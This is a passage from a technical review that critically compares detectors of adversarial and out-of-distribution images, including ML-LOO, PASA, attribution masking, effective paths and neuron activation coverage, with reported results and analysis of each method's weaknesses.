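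In small synthetic networks, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack from the feature directions, and PGD found nearly the same attack, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When they gave the network one dimension per class, so that no features had to overlap, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a narrow layer before the output. They compared an attack's effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. With a two-dimensional layer, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Heavy weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without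 a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may matter most when capacity is limited.

A high correlation also does not make an attacked input look abnormal, because a genuine car raises the ship logit too if the class directions for car and ship overlap. It would help a detector if attacks activated combinations of features that natural data never produces. Stevinson and colleagues claim that they do, but support the claim more by argument than by measurement.

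Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, and counted the active latents on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 latents on average, PGD images 351, and fast-gradient-sign images 128. The standard errors, over 100,000 images per condition, allow a rough estimate of how well the count alone would detect attacks. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, the last-stage count would separate PGD from clean images almost perfectly but have an AUROC of only about 0.53 on fast-gradient-sign images. The same calculation for the first stage gives about 0.91 on fast-gradient-sign images, so a detector that uses only the deepest layer could miss an attack that is easier to detect in an earlier one.

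The count includes active latents that may not influence the answer. It may also have risen partly because the autoencoders had never seen activations like these and represented them poorly. A detector could still use that increase, but it would be weaker evidence for interference. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a real network, so they don't claim to know how much of the vulnerability it explains.

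### Inputs that nobody has attacked

Most of this theory concerns attacks, and only parts of it apply to OOD inputs. The boundary argument applies when the network is unsure, but a confidence score also works in those cases. The argument gives little reason to expect large gradients on the house-number image that a CIFAR-10 network classified with 0.99 confidence.

The pattern of feature contributions is more promising here, at least in principle. An attack of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe adds the wrong class's predictive features, so it tends to imitate that class's profile. But nothing pushes a handwritten digit or a medical scan towards the usual profile of the class the network chooses, so its contributions are unlikely to fall into the normal proportions. However, the change may appear in different layers than it does under attack. When Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian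 noise to CIFAR-10 images, the relative change in activations peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then grew again, whereas under PGD it increased layer by layer. A detector that reads only the layers where attacks are most visible could miss much of the disturbance from noise.

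## Detectors that use attributions to the input

A detector for an image classifier can use the input pixels as its features. The sensitivity profile is then a map the size of the image, with 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 picture. Comparing these maps entry by entry would not work well, because a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, and which pixels matter depends on where it is. Most detectors of this kind therefore reduce the map to one or two numbers, which often capture only the overall magnitude of the sensitivities and not their pattern.

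### The spread of leave-one-out scores

ML-LOO, short for multi-layer leave-one-out, is the detector that Yang and colleagues built from leave-one-out masking. Its simple version looks only at the network's output. It masks each pixel value in turn, records the fall in the predicted class's probability, and computes the interquartile range of these attributions,

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi(x)) = Q_{0.75} - Q_{0.25}$$

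where $Q_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the attributions lie. The detector flags any image whose range exceeds a threshold.

The idea came from histograms for a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a common type of deep image network. Most images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack had more widely spread attributions than either their own originals or natural images in general. The standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) also separated the altered images from the natural ones, but the interquartile range had the highest AUROC on all three attacks that Yang and colleagues tried.

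The interquartile range doesn't depend on which pixels have which attributions. It also ignores the largest and smallest quarters of the values, where the obviously important pixels are, so it measures how much the network's answer depends on ordinary pixels. Doubling every attribution doubles the range, so it also measures the size of the attribution profile.

The boundary argument already predicts a larger profile for many attacks. If masking changes a two-class network's margin by the same small amounts at margins of 0.5 and 5, the interquartile range is about 35 times wider at 0.5. One could detect the same difference from the confidence score, with one forward pass instead of 3,073. Yang and colleagues similarly conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface. They also report that the simple version does poorly when attacks vary in confidence, as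 one would expect if it mostly measured closeness to the boundary.

### Looking for instability in hidden layers

The full version of ML-LOO also uses the masked images to attribute the activations of hidden neurons to the pixels. An altered image is almost identical to the original but ends up in a different class, so its representation must drift from one class towards the other as it passes through the layers. Yang and colleagues therefore expect some of these neurons to be unstable even when the final prediction is confident. The method computes the interquartile range of each neuron's attributions. Because neurons work on different scales, a logistic regression learns how to weight these ranges and combines them into one score.

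The regression has to learn from attacked examples, so clean data alone is no longer enough to build the detector. For each attack, Yang and colleagues altered 2,000 correctly classified test images. They trained the regression on 1,000 of the altered images and their originals, and tested it on the other 1,000 pairs. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, and a ResNet and a DenseNet (another deep architecture) for both CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100.

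They compared ML-LOO with three detectors that use hidden activations. LID estimates how many dimensions the data occupies around an input, the Mahalanobis detector measures an input's distance from typical activations for each class, and KD+BU combines a density estimate with a measure of the network's uncertainty. The table shows the results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where "best rival" is whichever of the three scored highest on each measure. In the table, the Boundary attack needs only the network's predicted labels, and JSMA changes as few pixels as possible.

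| Attack | ML-LOO, AUROC | Best rival, AUROC | ML-LOO, caught at 1% false positives | Best rival, caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 | 0.990 | 86% | 57% |
| PGD | 0.999 | 0.970 | 96% | 54% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.997 | 0.972 | 82% | 29% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 0.990 | 89% | 60% |
| Boundary | 0.997 | 0.990 | 92% | 64% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.986 | 46% | 49% |

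The AUROCs differ little, but at a 1% false-positive rate ML-LOO detects far more examples of every attack except JSMA. The advantage is less consistent on other networks. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.958 against Carlini–Wagner but detected only 7% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. None of the other detectors was a plain confidence score, so the table can't show whether the attributions were needed.

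In another experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the confidence constant of the Carlini–Wagner attack at random between 1 and 29, so that the attacked images had roughly the same spread of confidence as natural ones. A confidence threshold should then be nearly useless. ML-LOO, trained and tested on this mixture, reached an AUROC of 0.84, while the three other detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.65. This is good evidence that the attributions to hidden neurons carry information that the output does not. However, ML-LOO caught only 42% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate, which makes it less impressive as a working detector.

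Training on the mixture also made the detector worse at catching attacks that stopped at the boundary. Its AUROC on these attacks was 0.711, down from 0.995 after training on ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks, while its AUROC on very confident attacks was 0.988. Presumably the regression had learned to give little weight to signs of low confidence, because they did not distinguish attacked images in the training mixture. Similarly, after training on PGD attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, the AUROC was 0.996 for strong attacks but 0.767 for weak ones.

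Yang and colleagues also trained the detector on Carlini–Wagner images and tested it on the other attacks. The AUROC was at least 0.984 on DeepFool, Boundary and JSMA, which, like Carlini–Wagner, search for a minimal change. It was 0.879 on PGD and 0.796 on the fast gradient sign method, where the detector caught only 14% of attacks at 5% false positives. The regression seems to learn partly what adversarial images have in common and partly how one type of attack behaves.

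### Removing the pixels that matter most

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, avoid training on attacks. They use attributions to choose which pixels to remove from an image, then check whether the network's label changes. They hypothesize that an adversarial image gets its wrong label from a small number of pixels with high attributions, so removing those pixels should change the label. A genuine picture of a boat should still be classified as a boat after its high-attribution pixels are removed.

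The test first computes integrated gradients for the predicted class, with a black image as the baseline. It then blackens a chosen share of the pixels with positive attributions, starting with the highest. The network classifies the masked image, and the test treats a changed label as a sign of attack. Another version masks the pixels in small steps and records the share masked when the label first changes.

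Jha and colleagues argue that one check with the largest mask is enough, because masking more positively attributed pixels can only move the answer further in the same direction. This holds for a linear model, but a real network's label could change under a small mask and then change back under a larger one.

They tested the method on MNIST and ImageNet. The share of clean images whose label changes is the test's false-positive rate.

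| Dataset and mask | Clean images with a changed label | Attacked images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 20% | 19% | Fast gradient sign 72%, PGD 68%, DeepFool 67%, Carlini–Wagner 53% |
| ImageNet, top 0.4% | 33% | Fast gradient sign 71–76%, PGD 71%, DeepFool 95%, Carlini–Wagner 97% |

Masking clearly changes the labels of attacked images more often than those of clean images, but the false-positive rates are far too high for routine use. A smaller mask changes fewer clean labels, but it presumably misses more attacks too. It changed 6% of clean labels on MNIST when it covered the top 10%, and 18% on ImageNet when it covered the top 0.1%.

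The results don't establish that the wrong label depends on a few concentrated pixels. If an attack moves an image only just across the decision boundary, almost any disturbance may change its label. That would explain why the test works so well against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet, though not why Carlini–Wagner was the hardest attack to detect on MNIST. Masking the same number of random pixels would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiments didn't include this control. The concentrated-pixel hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with ML-LOO, which detects attacks because their attributions are more spread out.

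The case for concentration is much stronger for *adversarial patches*, which are stickers that an attacker can print and place in a scene to make the network recognise, for example, a toaster regardless of what else is there. Jha and colleagues added patches to 1,000 ImageNet images and kept those that the network misclassified as intended: 347 with a banana patch, 376 with a toaster patch and 747 with a smaller baseball patch. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of 99.7%, 98.1% and 99.2% of these images respectively. Most of the masked pixels were inside the patch, and smaller patches were easier to detect than larger ones. An attacker who wants a small sticker therefore has to concentrate its influence, which attributions reveal. False positives are still a problem, because the same masking changes the label of a third of clean images.

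### The same statistic in opposite directions

A threshold on the spread of attributions is useful only if the operator knows whether attacked images will fall above or below it. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) found in *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods in computer security, that this depends on the dataset. They attacked an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and measured the spread of the attributions by the median absolute deviation and the coefficient of the interquartile range. The latter is usually defined as the difference between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum, so it does not depend on the attributions' overall scale.

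| Dataset | Measure | Flag the image if | Precision | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Coefficient of the interquartile range | below 0.925 | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | Median absolute deviation | above 0.011 | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coefficient of the interquartile range | below 0.5 | 90.1% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median absolute deviation | below 0.75 | 99.6% | 93.5% |

Each rule works reasonably well on the dataset Bhusal and colleagues chose it for. But attacked MNIST digits had an unusually high median absolute deviation, while attacked CIFAR-10 photographs had an unusually low one. The MNIST rule would flag nearly every clean CIFAR-10 image, because most have a deviation above 0.75.

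The CIFAR-10 result also conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that attacks increase the spread on the same dataset. The difference may come from the attack, since Carlini–Wagner with its default settings stops near the decision boundary, while PGD can push an image far past it, where the gradient of the probability is tiny. But this doesn't explain why PGD raised the deviation on MNIST, and an operator who has seen only clean images can't tell whether an attack will raise or lower it.

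Detection also depends on the attribution method, and a method that gives better explanations can be worse at detecting attacks. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient separated clean from attacked images, but integrated gradients showed no statistically significant difference between them. In the same survey, integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient on most measures of explanation quality, including how faithfully the attributions reflect the network's behaviour. Bhusal and colleagues add that the threshold method is unsuitable for large images such as ImageNet's and cannot detect Carlini–Wagner attacks of mixed confidence.

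They also showed attribution maps to two security experts. One saw little difference between the normal and attacked maps. The other thought the coloured pixels were concentrated in the normal map and scattered in the attacked one, which agrees with ML-LOO but not with Jha and colleagues' hypothesis.

### Adding noise to an image

Several of the same researchers later built a detector that measures how much an image's attributions change under noise. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, named it after its method, prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis. The detector adds random Gaussian noise $\eta$ to an image $x$ and runs both versions through the network. It then computes

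$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x+\eta) - Z(x) \rVert_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x+\eta) - \mathrm{IG}(x) \rVert_1$$

where $Z$ is the vector of logits, $\mathrm{IG}$ is the map of integrated gradients, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. The first number measures how far the output moves, and the second how far the attributions move.

Bhusal and colleagues computed both numbers for 5,000 clean training images and chose thresholds that gave false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on other clean images. Their paper is inconsistent about how to combine the two tests. In most places an image counts as adversarial if either number fails its test, but in one place it counts as benign if either number passes. Flagging an image when either test fails can raise the false-positive rate from 1% to as much as 2%.

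On MNIST, noise changed the logits of attacked digits more than those of clean digits, but on CIFAR-10 it changed the logits of attacked photographs less than those of clean ones. The stronger the attack on CIFAR-10, the less the logits changed. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet showed the same pattern as CIFAR-10, and on all of these datasets the attributions changed in the same way as the logits.

Bhusal and colleagues explain this by where the images lie in the space of possible images. MNIST digits are simple and occupy a small region of that space, where the network is stable. A little noise leaves a clean digit in that region but moves an attacked one out of it. CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied, and many clean ones lie near a decision boundary, so noise affects them strongly. Attacked photographs lie outside the region covered by the training data and far from any boundary, so more noise has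 little effect. To support this explanation, Bhusal and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images from each dataset and their fast-gradient-sign versions. Clean and attacked digits overlapped, while most attacked photographs fell outside the area occupied by clean ones.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Closeness to a boundary makes the label and the probabilities sensitive to noise, but $\delta_1$ uses logits. If the logits were a linear function of the pixels, with weights $W$, then

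$$Z(x + \eta) - Z(x) = W\eta$$

and the same noise would have the same effect on every image, however close to a boundary it was. The network must therefore respond more steeply to noise around some images than around others, which a boundary alone doesn't explain. The datasets also differed in the amount of noise. The standard deviation was 0.5% of the pixel range on MNIST, 15% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. A faint disturbance and a heavy one may test different properties, so some of the reversal could come from the noise and not from the images.

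Bhusal and colleagues chose each of these noise levels by trying several and keeping the one that detected attacks best. PASA therefore depends partly on attacked examples, even though its thresholds come from clean images. Deciding whether to flag large changes or small ones also requires more than clean images.

They also derive a link between the two measurements. For a network with a single layer, $F(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, integrated gradients have an exact formula:

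$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[F(x) - F(u)\big] \, \frac{w_i (x_i - u_i)}{w \cdot (x - u)}$$

Here $u$ is the baseline, and each pixel's attribution is its share of the total change in output. Bhusal and colleagues wrongly conclude from this, using an approximation, that $\delta_2$ is proportional to the change in the output. Even for $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with a baseline of zero, noise of +0.1 on one pixel and −0.1 on the other leaves the output unchanged but changes the attributions by 0.2 in total. PASA benefits from this, because if $\delta_2$ were exactly proportional to the change in the output, it would add no information to $\delta_1$.

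The experiments suggest that the attributions contain information the logits don't, at least on large images. Bhusal and colleagues tested the logits and the attributions separately. The logits did better on a CIFAR-10 VGG network, an older design without a ResNet's shortcut connections. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the attributions did better and matched the combined detector almost exactly. On CIFAR-100, the two were about equal. On ImageNet, both were weaker alone, and the combined detector was much better than either.

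### PASA's results

For each attack, Bhusal and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly classified test images, altered them, and repeated this ten times. They used 14 settings: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), each at four budgets from 8/255 to 64/255, plus Carlini–Wagner and an automatically tuned version of PGD. BIM is nearly the same as PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby.

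They compared PASA with four other detectors:

- Feature squeezing simplifies the image with filters and checks how far the softmax output changes.
- TWS (from the title *Turning a weakness into a strength*) makes the same check with random noise.
- MagNet trains a second network to reconstruct clean images and flags those that it reconstructs badly.
- U-LOO is a stripped-down ML-LOO, which puts one threshold on the interquartile range of integrated gradients.

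The table gives AUROC averaged over all 14 settings.

| Network | PASA | MagNet | U-LOO | Feature squeezing | TWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
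| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

PASA has the highest average on every network except the MNIST one, but its lead over U-LOO is weak evidence about ML-LOO itself. U-LOO omits the hidden layers and the training on attacks, and it uses integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out scores. Yang and colleagues had already found integrated gradients less effective for this purpose, and the 2022 survey had found no significant difference in their spread on CIFAR-10. U-LOO's near-chance result on VGG is therefore unsurprising. It shows that the spread of integrated gradients is a poor signal on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show that ML-LOO fails there.

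The averages are also weighted towards large attacks. Only three of the 14 settings use a budget of 8/255, the usual limit in research on CIFAR-10. The largest budget, 64/255, lets every pixel change by a quarter of its range. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet at 8/255, PASA had an AUROC of 0.87 for the fast gradient sign method, 0.83 for PGD and 0.75 for BIM. At 64/255, its AUROC was at least 0.97 for all three.

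Feature squeezing and TWS scored far below chance on some attacks. Against PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, feature squeezing had an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.25. TWS had an AUROC of 0.14 at every budget, meaning that it rated the attacked image as more stable than the clean one in 86% of random pairs. Both methods are based on the assumption that a disturbance changes the network's output less for clean images than for attacked ones. But a strong attack drives the wrong class's probability close to 1, where softmax is almost flat, so the output barely changes when the detector disturbs the image.

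On PGD at 8/255, flagging stable images instead of unstable ones would raise TWS's AUROC from 0.14 to 0.86, slightly above PASA's 0.83. So some of PASA's lead comes from using the right direction on CIFAR-10, which has nothing to do with attributions. But reversing TWS would also lower its AUROCs on the fast gradient sign method from between 0.72 and 0.83 to between 0.17 and 0.28. PASA did well on both attacks with a single direction. It also beat even a reversed TWS on stronger PGD attacks, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. Using logits may help here, because they can still change when the probabilities have saturated.

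The AUROCs also hide large differences at the thresholds operators would use. PASA's results against PGD at 8/255 on the two CIFAR-10 networks were as follows:

| Network | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.83 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 52.0% |
| VGG | 0.74 | 53.7% | 55.0% | 55.3% |

By AUROC, PASA works better on the ResNet. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches four times as many attacks on VGG.

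PASA's weakest results on large images were against BIM. On the ImageNet ResNet, its AUROC was 0.37 at 8/255, 0.47 at 16/255 and 0.62 at the two larger budgets, while TWS scored 0.81 and 0.71 at the two smaller ones. At 16/255, PASA's AUROC was slightly worse than chance, yet it caught 36.9% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Allowing 10% false positives raised that only to 39.0%. The attacked images seem to fall into two groups. PASA scores over a third of them as so unusual that any reasonable threshold catches them, and most of the others as more normal than the average clean image.

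Against PGD at 8/255, the AUROC on the same network was 0.97. PGD and BIM differ mainly in the random start and the number of steps (40 for PGD and 10 for BIM), so such a large gap suggests that PASA is sensitive to details of how an attack runs, which is worrying for a detector meant to work against any attack.

PASA also did poorly against BIM and Carlini–Wagner on MNIST, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.62. Bhusal and colleagues blame the small images, which give integrated gradients fewer pixels to work with. But image size can't be the whole reason, because PASA scored at least 0.97 against the fast gradient sign method and PGD on the same dataset. Small changes were also hard to detect. When PGD limited the Euclidean length of the change to 64/255, PASA's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.59, though no other detector exceeded 0.55.

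Noise and attributions are not specific to images, and Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA on a network that classifies internet traffic as normal or malicious. PASA's AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on five attacks, while U-LOO's were between 0.63 and 0.76. The attacks changed the numbers that describe the traffic, such as packet counts, with no check that real traffic could produce the altered values.

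### How much the image alone reveals

MagNet doesn't measure what the classifier's answer depends on, yet it almost equalled PASA on the CIFAR-10 VGG network and beat it on MNIST. This raises the question of how much attributions help any of these detectors. Large changes to an input can be detected from the pixels alone. Li and colleagues' pixel-only network also showed this when it detected PGD perfectly but entirely missed DeepFool, which makes smaller changes.

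Some newer work abandons attributions for this reason, and because they are slow to compute and tied to one classifier. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from ML-LOO's) describes each image by 51 statistics. Nine come from its spatial frequencies and 39 from changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Two more describe edges and texture, and the last measures the image's distance from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then labels the image clean or adversarial. It was 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the type of attack it had trained on, and 86.2% to 99.6% accurate on other types.

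These accuracies are not comparable with PASA's AUROCs, and the classifier needs attacked images for training. Still, the accuracies suggest that a sensitivity detector should have to outperform both a detector that uses only the image and one that uses only the network's confidence. The same paper describes DoFA, which is closer to ML-LOO and extracts attribution maps from several convolutional layers to locate an attack's changes.

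### An attacker who knows about PASA

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against attackers who knew how it worked. They used PGD with a budget of 0.1 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where PASA normally has an AUROC of 0.98. They then added terms to the attack's objective that reward an altered image $x^*$ for resembling its original $x$ inside the network:

$$\min_{x^*} \; L(x^*) + c \, \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x^*) - \mathrm{IG}(x) \rVert_2 + \lVert Z(x^*) - Z(x) \rVert_2$$

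$L$ is the usual PGD loss, which pushes for a wrong label, and $c$ sets the weight of the attributions.

| Attack | Detector's AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| Also imitates the logits | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Also imitates the attributions | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Imitates both | 0.69 | 28.33 |

Every version of the attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the changes to the images were hardly larger than before. Bhusal and colleagues emphasise that the combined attack takes over 400 times as long, but that is still only half a minute per image, a minor obstacle for a determined attacker. They also point out that the attributions were hard to imitate, since the important regions of the attacked and original maps overlapped by only 43% on average when the attack targeted the attributions alone.

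PASA doesn't compare an image with its original, though, so the attacker doesn't need to imitate the original's map or logits. Copying the logits hinders the attack, because the original's logits favour the correct class. The attacker only has to bring $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ into the normal range. On CIFAR-10, that means making the altered image as sensitive to noise as an ordinary photograph, which the attack could optimise for directly by averaging over many random noise samples. Bhusal and colleagues did not try this attack, so PASA's AUROC against a well-informed attacker could be well below 0.69.

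## Detectors that use the neurons and paths behind a decision

Unlike pixels, neurons deep in a network keep much the same role when the object in the picture moves. A neuron that responds to fur, for example, tends to do so wherever the fur appears, so its entry in the sensitivity profile means roughly the same thing from one image to the next. A detector can therefore record which neurons usually support a decision and compare new inputs with that record.

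### Effective paths

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) borrowed an idea from compilers, which can record the routes a program most often takes through its code. They define an image's *effective path* as the small set of neurons and connections that together supply most of the predicted class's score.

Extraction starts at the output and works backwards. At first only the predicted class's neuron is active. The method multiplies the weight $w_k$ of each incoming connection by the activation $n_k$ of the neuron it comes from, sorts the products, and keeps the smallest set $K$ that supplies at least a share $\theta$ of the class neuron's value $n_p$:

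$$\min |K| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{k \in K} w_k n_k \ge \theta \, n_p$$

The method then marks the neurons at the far ends of these connections as active and repeats the step for each of them, layer by layer, down to the pixels. In a convolutional layer, it considers only the patch of the previous layer that feeds into the neuron. Qiu and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.5. Detection hardly changed for values between 0.5 and 1, but it got worse at 0.3.

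Each product $w_k n_k$ is gradient times activation for one connection, so the path is a sensitivity profile reduced to yes-or-no entries. This makes profiles easy to merge. The path of a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images. A new image's score is the share of its own connections $S$ that also belong to the path $S_p$ of its predicted class:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap S_p|}{|S|}$$

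The two-class example from the start of the report shows how this works. Suppose its three features get their values from two neurons, $a$ and $b$, which read two pixels, $p$ and $q$. The first training image has contributions of (4, 1, 0) to a score of 5, so the connection from $h_1$ alone supplies more than half the score. The second has contributions of (2, 1.8, 1.2) to the same score, so it takes the connections from both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to supply more than half. In the lower layers, assume one connection always supplies more than half of each active neuron's value.

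| Input | Connections into the class score | Into the features | Into $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image 1 | $h_1$ | $a \to h_1$ | $p \to a$ |
| Training image 2 | $h_1$, $h_2$ | $b \to h_1$, $b \to h_2$ | $q \to b$ |
| Class path | $h_1$, $h_2$ | $a \to h_1$, $b \to h_1$, $b \to h_2$ | $p \to a$, $q \to b$ |
| Altered input | $h_3$ | $b \to h_3$ | $q \to b$ |

The altered input has contributions of (1, 1, 3), so its path runs through $h_3$. Only one of its three connections is in the class path, so the input scores 1/3. Each training image scores 1, but so would an input that combined $a \to h_1$ from the first image with $b \to h_2$ from the second, which neither image used together. Merging the paths loses information about which connections occur together. It also loses how often each one occurs, so a connection that only one unusual training image used counts as much as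 one that every image used.

Classes seem to have their own paths. In LeNet, a small network for MNIST, two digits shared about half of all the connections that either used. The share averaged about 0.35 for the digit 1 and was highest, at 0.6, for the pair 5 and 8, which look alike. Nearly all normal test digits scored 1 on overlap with their predicted class, and most adversarial ones scored lower.

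For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues compute the overlap separately for each layer. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, attacks reduced the overlap most in the middle, where the layers change from convolutional to fully connected. They also trace a second path back from the runner-up class. On an attacked image, the runner-up is often the correct class, so this second path overlaps more with the runner-up's class path than it would on a normal image. The final score adds the first path's overlaps and subtracts the second's, with a weight for each layer.

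Those weights have to come from attacked images. Qiu and colleagues trained on 10% of the examples from all their attacks and tested on the rest, so they overstate it when they say the method needs no knowledge of a specific attack. However, about 100 training images were enough, and the detector also worked on types of attack that it had not trained on. On untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong class, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet, and mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for an ImageNet ResNet-50. BIM was the hardest to detect, at 0.82. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to an unusual runner-up path, which would make sense if BIM pushes an image so far into the wrong class that the correct one is no longer second. Images with no recognisable content, which are closer to OOD inputs, gave an AUROC of 0.91 on AlexNet.

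The main comparison in these tests was with an earlier method called *critical data routing paths*. Qiu and colleagues describe it as attaching an adjustable gate to every channel and retraining the gates for each image. The image's profile is the list of gate values, which lie between 0 and 10, with 1,152 values for AlexNet and 15,104 for ResNet-50. The values for different images cannot be merged into a class profile the way yes-or-no entries can. A detector that used the gates needed more training data and did worse on unfamiliar attacks. A linear model on effective paths outperformed even a random forest on the gates, except on adversarial patches and random images.

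Extracting the gates took 106 seconds for an AlexNet image, compared with 1.4 seconds for a full effective path. For a ResNet-50 image, the times were 406 and 68 seconds. Tracing the effective path through only the last few layers cut its time to 0.4 seconds for AlexNet and 0.8 seconds for ResNet-50, with little or no loss of accuracy on most attacks. None of these comparisons included a confidence score, although the softmax output also shows the second-ranked class.

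### How often training data produces a neuron's state

*Neuron activation coverage* keeps track of how often training data produces each neuron state, which effective paths discard. The paper of the same name (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023; not the group behind the energy score) takes the idea from software testing, where code that no test has run is more likely to contain a bug. It treats neuron states that training data rarely produces as similarly suspect.

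A neuron's state combines its activation $z_i$ with a gradient borrowed from GradNorm, a detector based on the network's weights:

$$\hat{z}_i = \sigma\!\left( z_i \, \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_i} \right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)$ measures how far the softmax output $p$ is from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class the same probability. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid with adjustable steepness, which squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the quantity inside the sigmoid is

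$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left( p_c - \frac{1}{C} \right) z_i \, \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_i}$$

where $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes. This is gradient times activation for every class, weighted by how far the class's probability is above or below an equal share. If the network is certain of its answer and the layer feeds straight into the logits, the sum is the neuron's contribution to the predicted class's lead over the average logit. If the network has no idea, the sum is zero. The state therefore mixes the pattern of contributions with confidence.

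The next step is to estimate how common each state is. The method runs a sample of training images through the network and estimates the density $\kappa_i$ of each neuron's states. The *coverage* of a state is

$$\Phi_i(\hat{z}_i) = \frac{\min\big(\kappa_i(\hat{z}_i),\, r\big)}{r}$$

where $r$ is the density that counts as full coverage. In practice the method divides the range of states into bins and counts the images in each. If 50 images count as full coverage, a bin with 10 has a coverage of 0.2, and one with 400 has a coverage of 1. The cap stops very common states from dominating the score. The detector averages coverage over the neurons in a layer, adds the averages for several layers, and flags inputs with a low total. A thousand training images are enough to fill the bins for a ResNet.

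Liu and colleagues tested what each part of the state adds, using ImageNet as the normal data and the last block of a ResNet-50. "Deviation" here means $p_c - 1/C$.

| Ingredients of the state | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 45.7% | 0.894 |
| Gradient of the logits | 84.2% | 0.641 |
| Deviation | 59.4% | 0.810 |
| Activation and gradient | 43.4% | 0.889 |
| Activation and deviation | 44.7% | 0.895 |
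| Gradient and deviation | 49.3% | 0.879 |
| All three | 26.9% | 0.946 |

Multiplying the activation by the gradient of the logits hardly helps unless the deviation is included too. This makes sense at the last block, where each logit's gradient is a fixed set of weights and the deviation determines which class's weights count for a particular input. So the gradient is useful here because it connects a neuron's activation to the class the network chose.

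On CIFAR-10, with digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as OOD data, the coverage method had an average FPR95 of 18.3%. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in activation space, was the best of 21 other detectors, at 24.3%. On CIFAR-100, coverage averaged 40.1% and the best other detector 50.7%, but coverage did worse than KNN on scenes, with an FPR95 of 73.6% against 60.7%. Its performance also depended heavily on which layers it used. With only the last block, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.58, and adding the block before it raised this to 0.85.

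For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and coverage had the best average AUROC over the two networks on all three OOD datasets. It worked reasonably well on both networks, though it was not always the best on each. On photographs of plants and animals, ASH, a detector that reshapes activations, scored 0.971 on the ResNet and coverage scored 0.965. On the transformer, ASH scored 0.506 and coverage scored 0.937.

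The method needs careful tuning, which is a practical weakness. With the last block of the CIFAR-10 network, raising the sigmoid steepness from 100 to 1,000 lowered the AUROC from 0.932 to 0.547. The chosen steepness ranged from 0.001 to 3,000 across layers and networks. Liu and colleagues chose it using a validation set that contained OOD images, which an operator may not have.

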